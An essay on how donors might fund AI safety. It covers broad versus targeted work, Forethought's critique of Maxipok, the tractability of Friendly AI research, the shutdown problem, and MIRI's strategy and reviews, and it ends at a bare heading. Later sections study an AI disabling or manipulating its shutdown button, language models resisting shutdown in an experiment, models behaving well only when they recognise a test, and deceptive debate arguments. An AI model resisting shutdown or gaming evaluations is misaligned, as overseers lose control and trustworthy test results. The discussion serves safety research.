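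Feedback is often quicker too. In an interview, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), Beckstead gave the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting as a model case of broad work. If officials and commentators made precise predictions, anyone could check them, and a funder could learn within a year or two whether training had made the forecasters more accurate. But the funder would still not know whether more accurate forecasters lead a government to make better decisions about AI.

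Broad work also has a much longer record. Beckstead would far rather live now than 200 years ago, and he credits the difference largely to science and technology. But he added that we can't tell from history whether faster progress leads to a better outcome in the very long run. Progress also created new dangers, and Wiblin pointed out that nobody in the 1800s had any real means of wiping out humanity.

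### Existing funding and mixed effects

Ord answers the historical examples by pointing out that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century. The man in 1500 had no man-made threat to humanity to work on, but a researcher today can name several and can run experiments on early versions of AI.

Ord also notes that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. If the ratio is 20,000 to one, a 1% increase in broad spending would have to remove 20,000 times as much AI risk as a 1% increase in targeted spending for a donation to do equal good in either.

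That is a strong argument against giving to education or economic growth in general. It is weaker against neglected kinds of broad work, such as forecasting, which gets a tiny fraction of what the world spends on schools. Ord's comparison also dates from 2020 and covers all existential risks, so it overstates the gap for AI safety, whose funding has since grown.

The effects of broad work may also fade, just as the bombed cities in Thorstad's examples recovered. Beckstead expects progress to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. If he is right, faster growth now won't make people richer in 20 million years, because it only brings them to the plateau sooner. He thinks it matters much more which plateau they reach than how soon they reach it.

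Faster growth does change how long people spend in danger. Beckstead distinguishes dangers that build up every year, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a particular step, such as building the first very powerful AI. Suppose nuclear war adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Reaching a safer state one year earlier avoids 0.1 points of risk but leaves one year less to prepare for AI. If losing that year raises the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points, faster growth increases the total risk.

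Beckstead guessed that faster growth helps on balance, since prosperous societies tend to be more peaceful and readier to compromise. He was less sure of this if AI might arrive within a couple of decades. Wiblin worried that growth helps everybody, including people who do harm without meaning to, and thought such harm might make up most human activity. Both thought it safer to improve values, wisdom and forecasting, which are harder to misuse. In an earlier talk, *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* (2016), Wiblin had recommended promoting peace and wisdom alongside targeted work on existential risk.

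Beckstead moved towards targeted work over the years. He told Wiblin that he had waited for better-informed people to produce an argument that AI was less important than it seemed, and had mostly not heard one. Broad work was also more popular and therefore less neglected. He thought people should prefer broad work if they believe nobody can plan for technologies more than five or ten years away, and targeted work on a few of the dangers if they believe people can reasonably anticipate those.

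The case for foresight about AI is stronger now than when Beckstead gave his talk in 2013, because researchers can study capable systems directly. If those systems mean less time remains, slow, broad projects have also become less attractive.

Some broad work could take effect quickly, however. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* proposes AI tools that would help people take in more information, think more clearly and coordinate better while AI is changing the world. These tools could be in use within a few years, so they would avoid most of the discount that weakens the iodine chain. A donor would still need to find out which tools companies will build anyway.

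### Lasting changes short of catastrophe

In January 2026, Forethought developed the idea of trajectory changes further. Its target was a rule that Bostrom calls Maxipok, which tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought splits the value of any action into two parts:

value of action = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 refers to doing nothing and 1 to taking the action. Maxipok counts only the first part, which is the gain from making survival more likely. The second part is the gain from making the future better if humanity survives.

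Forethought tests Maxipok on an imaginary world government. In the example, advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century, and a strong world government would remove that risk. But it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If the future without it is worth 100 units, the first part of the formula is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, so the world government does more harm than good, yet someone following Maxipok would choose it.

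Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because little could then be gained except by moving from the first group to the second. This might be so because any reasonably good civilisation would gradually discover what is best and do it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to find out. There may also be a limit to how good a future can be, so that a hundred billion happy and free people would already come close to it. Few people would give up such a future for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Forethought takes this intuition seriously but doesn't think it rescues the rule. It adds that different groups may divide up the future's resources, with some using them well and others badly, so the result would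 be somewhere in the middle.

Forethought thinks that some decisions could become locked in this century, including who controls artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), what rights digital minds have, and who owns resources in space. It suggests delaying such decisions, perhaps with treaties that expire unless governments renew them, or improving them by making sure that no single country or company dominates. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that space matters because a country with a temporary technological lead could claim energy within the solar system equal to a billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and then outgrow every rival without a war.

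These proposals are good evidence that there are ways to improve the far future besides preventing catastrophe, but they give much less support to broad work. A treaty on space resources is a targeted project aimed at a particular decision, and a donor persuaded by Forethought should probably pay for lawyers and diplomats before schools. Several of the decisions also depend on AI. The formula multiplies its second part by P₁, the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, so a better space treaty is worth little if an uncontrolled AI takes the resources anyway.

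### Widening the moral circle

Moral circle expansion means persuading people to care about beings whose interests they now mostly ignore, including animals and, if some future software can suffer, digital minds. Its supporters accept that the far future matters enormously, but many doubt that it will be good. People have exploited weaker beings throughout history, and a civilisation with advanced AI could create such beings in vast numbers for work, entertainment or experiments. An aligned AI would not prevent this if its owners wanted it, and might even help them do it.

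Supporters of moral circle expansion also argue that more is at stake. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, moving from the worst to the best is worth twice as much as moving from extinction to the best. But this compares the largest possible effects, while a donor needs to know how much one more campaign would change attitudes. Even an advocate who ranks moral circle expansion above alignment research finds the comparison of scale not very useful, and relies more on the claim that hardly anyone is working on it.

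Beckstead said in his thesis that reducing suffering on factory farms does very little to shape the far future. Supporters of moral circle expansion can partly agree. One advocate expects factory farming to disappear eventually because it is an inefficient way to produce food, and worries more about how people will treat other kinds of minds. If so, a campaign that only replaces one cheap source of meat with another would achieve little in the long run. To produce a trajectory change, a campaign would have to change what people think they owe to any being that can suffer, and the new attitude would have to last until people make the important decisions about AI.

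Nobody has good evidence about how often campaigns achieve this. The advocate admits that most of the disagreement rests on intuition, and would like more research on how past social and technological changes happened. Moral circle expansion also depends on the success of other work, since people's sympathies will shape the future only if people, or an AI that follows their wishes, remain in charge. If the chance of that is one in two, better attitudes lose half their expected value. The advocate thinks the most compelling opposing argument is that technical research may be more tractable than social change.

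## Is there a definite research path to fund?

Technical research can be more tractable than social change only if researchers know where to begin. In 2010 a critic of the Singularity Institute argued on the forum LessWrong that nobody knew where to begin on Friendly AI. He accepted that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable, but doubted that researching it was a cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. The institute spent much of the next four years turning its concerns into a list of open problems, and funders have since published much longer lists.

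### Tasks and problems

The critic asked whether anyone had taskified the problem, that is, broken it into steps that someone already knows how to start on. Making a sandwich is a task for a person with bread, a filling and a knife, but without bread it becomes a problem that skill at the other steps can't solve. Money helps with a task by paying more people to carry out the steps, but if nobody knows the steps, extra researchers have nothing definite to do. He thought a problem had to be taskified before anyone could solve it, though that alone would not guarantee a solution.

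Past successes can make this condition look easy to meet, because people remember the problems that someone solved and forget the rest. People have built skyscrapers, worked out what distant stars are made of and landed on the Moon, all of which once seemed out of reach. But the critic pointed to Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory*, which is full of questions no one has answered. One, which goes back to the ancient Greeks, is whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers, meaning numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. The critic concluded that research had succeeded partly because people chose their problems well.

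He could imagine a research path towards general AI. Theorists had already defined AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer could run it, but programmers could try to approximate it. He found nothing similar for Friendly AI, which he compared to Freeman Dyson's idea of enclosing a star to collect its energy. That idea is easy to describe, but an engineer wouldn't know what to do first. He couldn't even see how to start getting an AI to recognise human beings as a special category, because nobody knew how the AI would work.

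That example is dated, since language and image models now recognise people easily, thanks to general progress in machine learning rather than Friendly AI research. But recognition was only part of the difficulty. As MIRI explained in its 2014 agenda, people know that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its makers intended and still pursue something else. A donor who funded work on recognition in 2010 would probably have wasted the money, while the question of how to make an AI act on what it understands was still open.

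### The replies of 2010

One participant compared Friendly AI to the atomic bomb. He said nobody had a clear approach to building one in 1939, yet six years later two bombs had killed vast numbers of people. The critic doubted that nuclear physics had been so primitive, but partly conceded after reading up on the history. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford had called hopes of atomic power "moonshine". Albert Einstein had compared bombarding atoms with particles to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and Niels Bohr had also thought the chances remote. The critic said he would now give less weight to experts who dismiss a future technology.

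He still had two reservations. The first was that the bomb is memorable because it worked. As somebody else pointed out, the physicists of 1939 didn't know how to teleport or travel back in time either. The second, which mattered more to him, was that the institute's research programme was still too broad for anyone to make progress on it.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei split, so by 1939 physicists knew what to measure next, beginning with how many neutrons each split released. Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr had given their opinions before that discovery. The example is good evidence that a hopeless-looking problem can become a list of tasks within months. But the discovery came from people studying uranium with no plans for a bomb, so the example is weaker evidence for funding a programme aimed at the final goal before anyone knows the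 steps.

Another participant proposed a path through decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good. Researchers would first work out what information defines a decision problem. Then they would find a way to extract that information from a person, which would give a precise statement of what people are trying to achieve. Finally, they would design an efficient program that continues solving the same problem. The critic agreed that this would be a visible way forward if people could finish every stage in time, but only the first stage was clear enough to start.

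He added that almost any basic science might help as much. Solid-state physics could lead to cheap technologies that meet people's needs and so reduce political unrest. Governments facing less unrest might take more care with military AI, which would give researchers time to find a better approach to safety. If decision theory started to look tractable, academics would probably work on it without charitable funding.

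Like the iodine example, the physics story was weak because it needed many uncertain things to happen in turn. Decision theory needed fewer steps, but one was to extract a person's values from their brain or behaviour, which nobody knew how to do. The chance of completing that step might have been 10% or one in a million. Without some idea of which, a donor had no good reason to prefer decision theory to physics just because it sounded closer to the goal.

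A third participant offered a recipe that he thought was full of concrete tasks:

1. Use neuroscience to discover what people value and how they reason about morality.
2. Automate that reasoning and apply it to those values, to produce an ideal for behaviour.
3. Design a general AI and give it the ideal as its goal.

Others objected to the first step, arguing that most people's views about the nature of morality are confused, so a faithful description of them might be a bad guide for an AI. The critic asked for a written list of the tasks. "Discover what people value" is not a task in the way that a brain scan is, because nobody can say which scans would show what they value.

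A visiting fellow at the institute reported that he and others were already drawing up a roadmap. They had lists of hundreds of subproblems, but did not yet know which ones needed solving or whether they had phrased them correctly. The critic welcomed this, because he saw value in research to identify specific tasks, though he doubted the value of other research on Friendly AI until the problem had been broken into such tasks.

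This concession makes his objection to direct research much weaker, because a donor can also fund the work of finding the steps. The donor should then expect the first result to be a list of problems, and could test the list by asking mathematicians outside the institute whether they could begin working on it.

### Writing the problems down

Muehlhauser wrote in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012) that people who became convinced of the problem's importance often asked first what the technical research agenda was. At the time, the institute had explained little of it. He estimated that a proper document would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. He also wanted to keep much of the agenda secret, as one might with the DNA sequence of an artificial virus. Donors would have been unable to judge that part.

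Muehlhauser described most of the problems as still philosophical, and expected much of the work to be stating them precisely enough for a mathematician to work on. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said his next step was to describe a batch of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*.

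One of the first to appear concerned an AI that rewrites itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff, describes an AI that builds a successor only after proving that the successor will act safely. The successor likewise acts only after proving that its action is safe. Because the successor is cleverer, the first AI can't check in advance every action the successor might take. It must instead prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

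If an AI and its successor use the same system of proof, the AI must prove that its own system can be trusted before it can approve the successor. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this about itself in general. The AI would therefore have to reject even a good successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions for agents that reason by strict logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any practical AI must.

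Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that a million rewrites all go well is about 37%. For ten million rewrites, it is about one in 22,000. A commenter named Jonah replied that the risk might shrink as the AI improved. If it were 1% at the first rewrite, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on, the total would stay below 2%. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody would still have to explain why the risk should shrink so quickly.

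By the time of its 2014 agenda, MIRI had rules for choosing problems. It called a problem tractable if it was concrete and researchers could make progress on it immediately. It left out crowded subjects, such as methods for verifying ordinary software, even if they were useful. It also wanted work that would help with aligned systems in particular and that people could not safely leave to an AI, such as removing an AI's incentive to deceive its programmers, since an AI with that incentive should not be relied on to remove it.

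These rules answered the challenge about basic science fairly well, since solid-state physics would fail nearly all of them. MIRI's own topics did not fully meet the rules. MIRI admitted that progress on decision theory might make intelligent systems easier to build in general. It also thought progress on the problems was possible in the near future, but was less sure that anyone could solve them completely.

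The agenda did give outsiders problems to work on. In one, an AI's only goal is to increase the amount of diamond in the world, and its programmers have defined diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the AI later learns that the world runs on quantum physics, how should it identify diamond in its new model of the world? In another, an AI learns values from examples. If the examples label happy people as good, the AI may conclude that it should build simple dolls that imitate happiness. MIRI asked how such an AI could notice that its examples don't distinguish people from dolls, and check with someone.

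### A problem that anyone can start on

Stating the shutdown problem from the same agenda requires no advanced mathematics. The goal is to design an AI that switches off when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

Suppose an AI earns 100 points for finishing a job, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will press its shutdown button first. The AI can disable the button or trick someone into pressing it, but loses one point for doing either. The programmers choose how many points it earns for shutting down when someone presses the button. For each choice, the other columns of the table give the points the AI can expect from each course of action.

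| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 99 | −1 |
| 50 | 90 | 99 | 49 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 150 | 110 | 99 | 149 |

An AI that maximises its expected points disables the button in the first two rows and gets itself switched off in the last. It leaves the button alone only if the payment for shutting down is between 95 and about 101 points. Even a payment in that range can fail if the job's value is slightly different from what was expected. If the job turns out to be worth 120 points and the payment stays at 100, the AI expects 119 points from disabling the button and 116 from leaving it alone, so it disables the button.

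Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which in this example would adjust the payment so that it always equals what the AI would have expected to earn if the button were not pressed. MIRI called this a partial solution. The AI no longer gains by interfering with the button, but it gains nothing by maintaining it either. If a wire comes loose and mending it would lose the AI one point, the AI will leave it loose. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and three co-authors asked in 2015 for systems that also tend to repair broken safety measures and that preserve the programmers' ability to correct the systems as they develop.

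Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* suggested another approach, which is to build an AI that is unsure what people want. Such an AI can treat people's attempt to stop it as evidence that it is doing something wrong, so it has a reason to let them switch it off. MIRI had already objected that an AI of this kind learns what people want by some fixed method, and if that method is faulty, the AI still has an incentive to stop people from changing it.

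The philosopher Elliott Thornley later narrowed the problem to two conditions. The AI must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must not try to prevent or cause the press. He then proved three theorems, summarised in *The Law of Stop* (2026), which show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions on rational choice will often try to control the button, even when they must give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an AI useful, such as patience and a readiness to distinguish between options, can strengthen this incentive.

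Some recent work questions whether causing a shutdown is always bad. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the condition against causing one, because people might want an AI to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. This is like deliberately choosing the last row of the table and making the button very hard to reach. A weak AI can't reach it and does the work instead, while an AI powerful enough to escape control switches itself off. The paper also discusses the proposal's obvious dangers. The AI might blow up the world to make sure it is off, or first build other powerful systems to check that it had shut down.

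The shutdown problem is therefore a task in the critic's sense. A student can test a proposed rule with arithmetic, find where it fails and propose another. Thornley's theorems also save later researchers time by showing which combinations of properties to avoid. But after more than a decade there is no generally accepted solution, and researchers still disagree about what one should do, so a donor can fund definite steps like these but won't know how many more are needed.

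Researchers can also now study shutdown in real systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way to turn any record of an AI's actions into a shutdown test, cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, which found that an unfinished task leads some of the most advanced language models to resist shutdown. Nobody gave those models a table of points, so the result doesn't confirm the mathematical model, but it makes the problem much harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

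### What funders pay for now

In 2010 one participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the world spent $1–2 million a year on Friendly AI research. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund that awarded over £27 million in its first round. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several charities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports more than 60 grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, an average of roughly £450,000.

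That is a large sum for this kind of work. When the fund announced its first £15 million, Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. ARIA, a British research agency that also joined the fund, had committed £59 million to its separate Safeguarded AI programme.

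UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try and to design systems that don't try. These goals are hardly more definite than "build a Friendly AI". One of the fund's outside supporters acknowledges, in an endorsement UK AISI published, that making such goals concrete will take a great deal of research. UK AISI divides them into questions for particular academic disciplines so that researchers can start with the tools they already have.

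Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, is one of the clearest examples. As AI systems become more capable, people will have to supervise work they can't fully check. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge who knows less than either. Its supporters hope a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one.

This hope can fail because of the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose one debater gives a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but all of them look plausible, and the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. If there is only one mistake and the judge has time to check ten steps at random, the judge will miss it 99 times out of 100. The judge can't reject every long argument, since many true conclusions need one. UK AISI's alignment team wants to know whether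 better debate rules can remove the dishonest debater's advantage. A complexity theorist can work on that question without having trained a language model.

The same team explains why even a solution might not be enough. The usual mathematics of learning would guarantee correct behaviour in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 10,000, a system that makes a million decisions will get about 100 wrong. Random errors might do little damage, but a system that could choose when to fail might save all 100 for the occasions when failure would do the most harm. The team therefore treats finding guarantees that hold against such a system as a further research problem.

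Other disciplines have their own questions. UK AISI asks how to arrange the work of people who rate an AI's answers during training so that the AI doesn't learn from their mistakes, since raters get tired, share biases and miss things. To keep the question manageable, it assumes that every answer has a true quality that somebody could know in principle. That assumption is reasonable for a computer program or a prediction, but it leaves out many of the moral questions that made Friendly AI look so hard in 2010.

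UK AISI's *Learning Theory* raises the concern that a model may do well in training and then act unsafely elsewhere, for instance because conditions are unfamiliar or because someone deliberately gives it a misleading request. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes a programme to find ways to turn such concerns into tests with measurable results. One of the programme's two areas covers tasks that people lack the knowledge, money or time to check properly.

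The critic's original complaint is out of date, because a donor in 2026 can choose among dozens of research questions that competent people know how to start on. However, money alone doesn't keep a programme going. The Alignment Project has closed to applications and is unlikely to run a similar round in 2026, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Can a concrete problem be the wrong one?

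A research problem can be concrete and still be irrelevant to the AI systems that later prove dangerous. In the 2013 discussion of self-modifying AI, Jonah argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own rules for judging positions. He said there might be ten billion such models, each about equally likely to resemble the real thing, so it is unclear why a proof about one of them would help.

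Yudkowsky replied that research isn't like guessing a password, because ideas developed for one computer program are useful in others. Otherwise, the field would have to start again with every new program. He would also be interested in a paper about an economy that could build a successor with the same underlying values. He didn't claim that a practical AI would resemble the agents in his paper, but he thought that working on a precise model would reveal exactly what was missing, as AIXI had done by giving people something definite to criticise.

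He was right that a theory can be useful without describing the final machine, but not every theory is useful, and Jonah's figure of ten billion was only a guess. A graduate student in machine learning doubted that an AI would need a formal proof before changing itself, and thought researchers would solve most of the problems MIRI works on in the course of building any advanced AI. He still thought it reasonable for MIRI to continue, because a field makes better progress when people with different intuitions follow them. Another critic noted that programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every possible program. He thought MIRI had not explained why the limits of logic would cause more trouble for an AI.

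Jonah would have preferred to wait until people knew more about how advanced AI would work. He compared the problem to early bridge-building, when engineers could combine materials and designs in trillions of ways. Once they learned that a material was too weak for any bridge, they could rule out every design that used it. Experiments on real AI systems might narrow the search in the same way.

Such experiments are now possible, but MIRI warns in its agenda that even extensive testing is insufficient for a system cleverer than its designers, unless they also understand why it should go on behaving well. It gives the example of a computer program that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular electrical signal. Unexpectedly, the evolved circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. This solution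 would never have appeared in a simulation without those computers.

The difficulty is greater if an AI can recognise a test. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 20 out of 100 trials before extra training and in only one afterwards. Suppose also that the trained model recognises 90 of the trials as tests and behaves well in all of them, so its one failure is among the ten it doesn't recognise. It would then resist 10% of the time in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. The training would have halved the problem, but the trials would show a 20-fold improvement. Tests made from records of ordinary work might be harder to recognise, which is one reason to develop methods such as *ShutdownMod*. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* warns that people may be unable to tell whether safety research has succeeded.

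Researchers who study current models can at least check whether their methods carry over from one generation to the next. If a technique developed on one model still works on three successive, more capable ones, that is evidence in its favour. It is weaker evidence about the first AI that could escape human control, because none of the earlier models could have escaped. Failures usually carry over better than successes. If a method can't prevent a weak model from deceiving its testers, few people would rely on it with a strong one. Some methods are exceptions, such as asking an AI to find faults in another AI's work, which may fail at first only because the AI isn't yet capable enough.

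UK AISI accepts in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that what works for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". It also notes that most research on the inner workings of models is experimental, and so relies on past behaviour to predict future systems. This is part of its case for funding theory alongside experiments. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI hopes that the right mathematical concept could suddenly make a difficult safety problem approachable, as entropy did for the study of information.

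A donor choosing between theory and experiment can estimate two numbers: the chance that the work will apply to dangerous systems, and how much progress the money would buy if it does. Suppose $1 million would buy ten units of progress on a theory with a 2% chance of applying, or one unit on an experimental method with a 40% chance. The expected progress is 0.2 units for the theory and 0.4 for the experiments. If the theory's chance of applying were 5%, its expected progress would be 0.5 units, making it the better choice. These figures are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on whether the work will apply. A well-defined problem and a steady supply of results do little to establish that it will.

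## What happened at the organisation that put direct research first?

MIRI spent years developing theory about AI that didn't yet exist, hoping the theory would still apply once someone built it. It also tried indirect routes before and after this work, and published its reasons when it changed course. One small organisation's experience can't settle whether research should come first, but a donor can learn from what MIRI tried, how much it cost and why its leaders gave it up.

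### From building AI to trying to stop it

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), written soon after Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive, describes how the institute's aim changed. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption once he looked closely at the problem, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. The change was gradual, since he was already writing about Friendly AI in 2001.

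From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly built communities. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays that led to the forum LessWrong. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other technologies, according to MIRI's own history. Some of its plans had little to do with AI. Staff told Karnofsky (2011) that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, had proposed a panel of well-known experts to interpret research on subjects such as nutrition.

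In 2013 MIRI moved to mathematical research. It had sold the summit to another organisation, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2017 its leaders became more worried that advanced AI might arrive soon, and they began a new programme that involved far more engineering and remained the main effort until 2020. After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and communications its priority in 2023.

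Changing direction so often has a drawback. MIRI gave up the summit, its annual public conference, and a decade later had to build up its public outreach again. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) wondered whether keeping the summit would have given MIRI a strong platform for advocacy, though nobody can know.

### Karnofsky's objections

In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. The following year he discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given MIRI more than $1.6 million. In the published exchange (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn said he would like to see tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it starts to behave abnormally. When he admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so long before anyone needed them, Karnofsky replied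 that this was exactly his concern.

Karnofsky (2012) then published a long criticism of the institute's arguments and of the institute itself. In one objection, he imagined that the institute wrote a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it and found no mistake. He thought that if the institute then switched the AI on, the chance of disaster would still be over 90%, because complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them as they go. He quoted a comment pointing out that cryptographers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice.

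Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best route and start driving. He expected that even very advanced AI could run as a tool, and he thought this would be much safer. People could then use the tool to work out how to make an agent Friendly, and he thought it might help so much that all earlier theory became unnecessary.

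Supporters of the institute had told him that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do that was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the right response would be to stop people from launching unsafe agents. MIRI reached a similar conclusion 11 years later.

The objection about proof is strong against a charity that plans to build an AI and switch it on, but weaker against research for others, who might use a theory alongside tests. The tool argument has a mixed record. The first popular chatbots were much like the tools Karnofsky described, and nobody had programmed them to maximise an overall goal. But companies soon turned the same kind of model into agents that act for their users, even though they could build a safer tool.

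Karnofsky was blunter about the organisation itself. He saw no specific evidence that the staff were suited to their task, and thought that withholding money was probably better for the institute's mission than donating, given how much money it already had. Muehlhauser, who reviewed a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing. In a comment on the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said the institute was already making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted this frankness in the institute's favour.

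### Who was the research for?

In October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he began by asking whether the work was likely to have a direct effect on how AI turned out, and whether MIRI's strategy was aimed at the right group of people.

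Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing an AI project results that would make its AI safe 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning and design everything around it, though they didn't have to be MIRI. But he wanted to gather people who would do the research more than people who might influence somebody else's project.

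Muehlhauser had other reasons. He thought MIRI had to start on the technical problems because nobody else would. He also expected to learn things about the strategic situation that he could learn only by trying to design a safe AI. Technical problems attracted more capable people than strategy did, and academics took them more seriously. Other groups had also taken over much of the community-building and strategy work. Some of these are reasons to do direct research as a kind of field-building, which could succeed even if the theorems proved useless.

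Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also said that the more technical safety work people do, the later in an AI's development they can add the results. Building safety in from the start, he said, takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the builders early. Amodei asked whether a neural network vision system that nobody fully understood would be too dangerous to use in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with such a component if it only learned to perceive. He worried far more about parts that chose the AI's actions or rewrote its code.

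If Steinhardt was right, MIRI had chosen the plan that needed the most outreach just as it was shifting its effort from outreach to mathematics. That makes the answer to Karnofsky's first question discouraging. Yudkowsky said that the research would help only if the people who built advanced AI shared his level of concern from the start, and that no existing AI project came close.

### What outside reviewers thought

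In 2016, Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's mathematical research in unusual detail. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers, Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah, reviewed the four written papers between them, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their conclusions.

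The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Together, the five results were about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, so 18 months at that rate cost about $2.5 million, although the money also paid for workshops, administration and other research.

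MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the verdict on quality is weak evidence. For example, if reviewers with so little time would be unimpressed by 90% of good work in this field and 95% of poor work, their being unimpressed would barely change the odds that the work was good. But this defence creates a different problem for MIRI, because if specialists can't recognise good results after careful reading, the engineers who build AI will have trouble using them.

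The advisers' judgement of the work's relevance has held up better. They generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Ten of those years have passed, and the leading AI systems all use deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

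The funder gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because its own assessment of MIRI might be wrong, and few other funders would support such unusual work. It also wanted more technical people, with more varied ideas, to take up AI safety. The advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early and in depth.

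The grant was smaller than it might have been, but it was the largest MIRI had received, and the institute hoped to double its research team (MIRI 2016). Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced another $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the earlier grant. A further $2.65 million over two years followed in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. Open Philanthropy ranks first in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, with $15.9 million in total, nearly three times as much as the next donor, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin.

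### The research that "largely failed"

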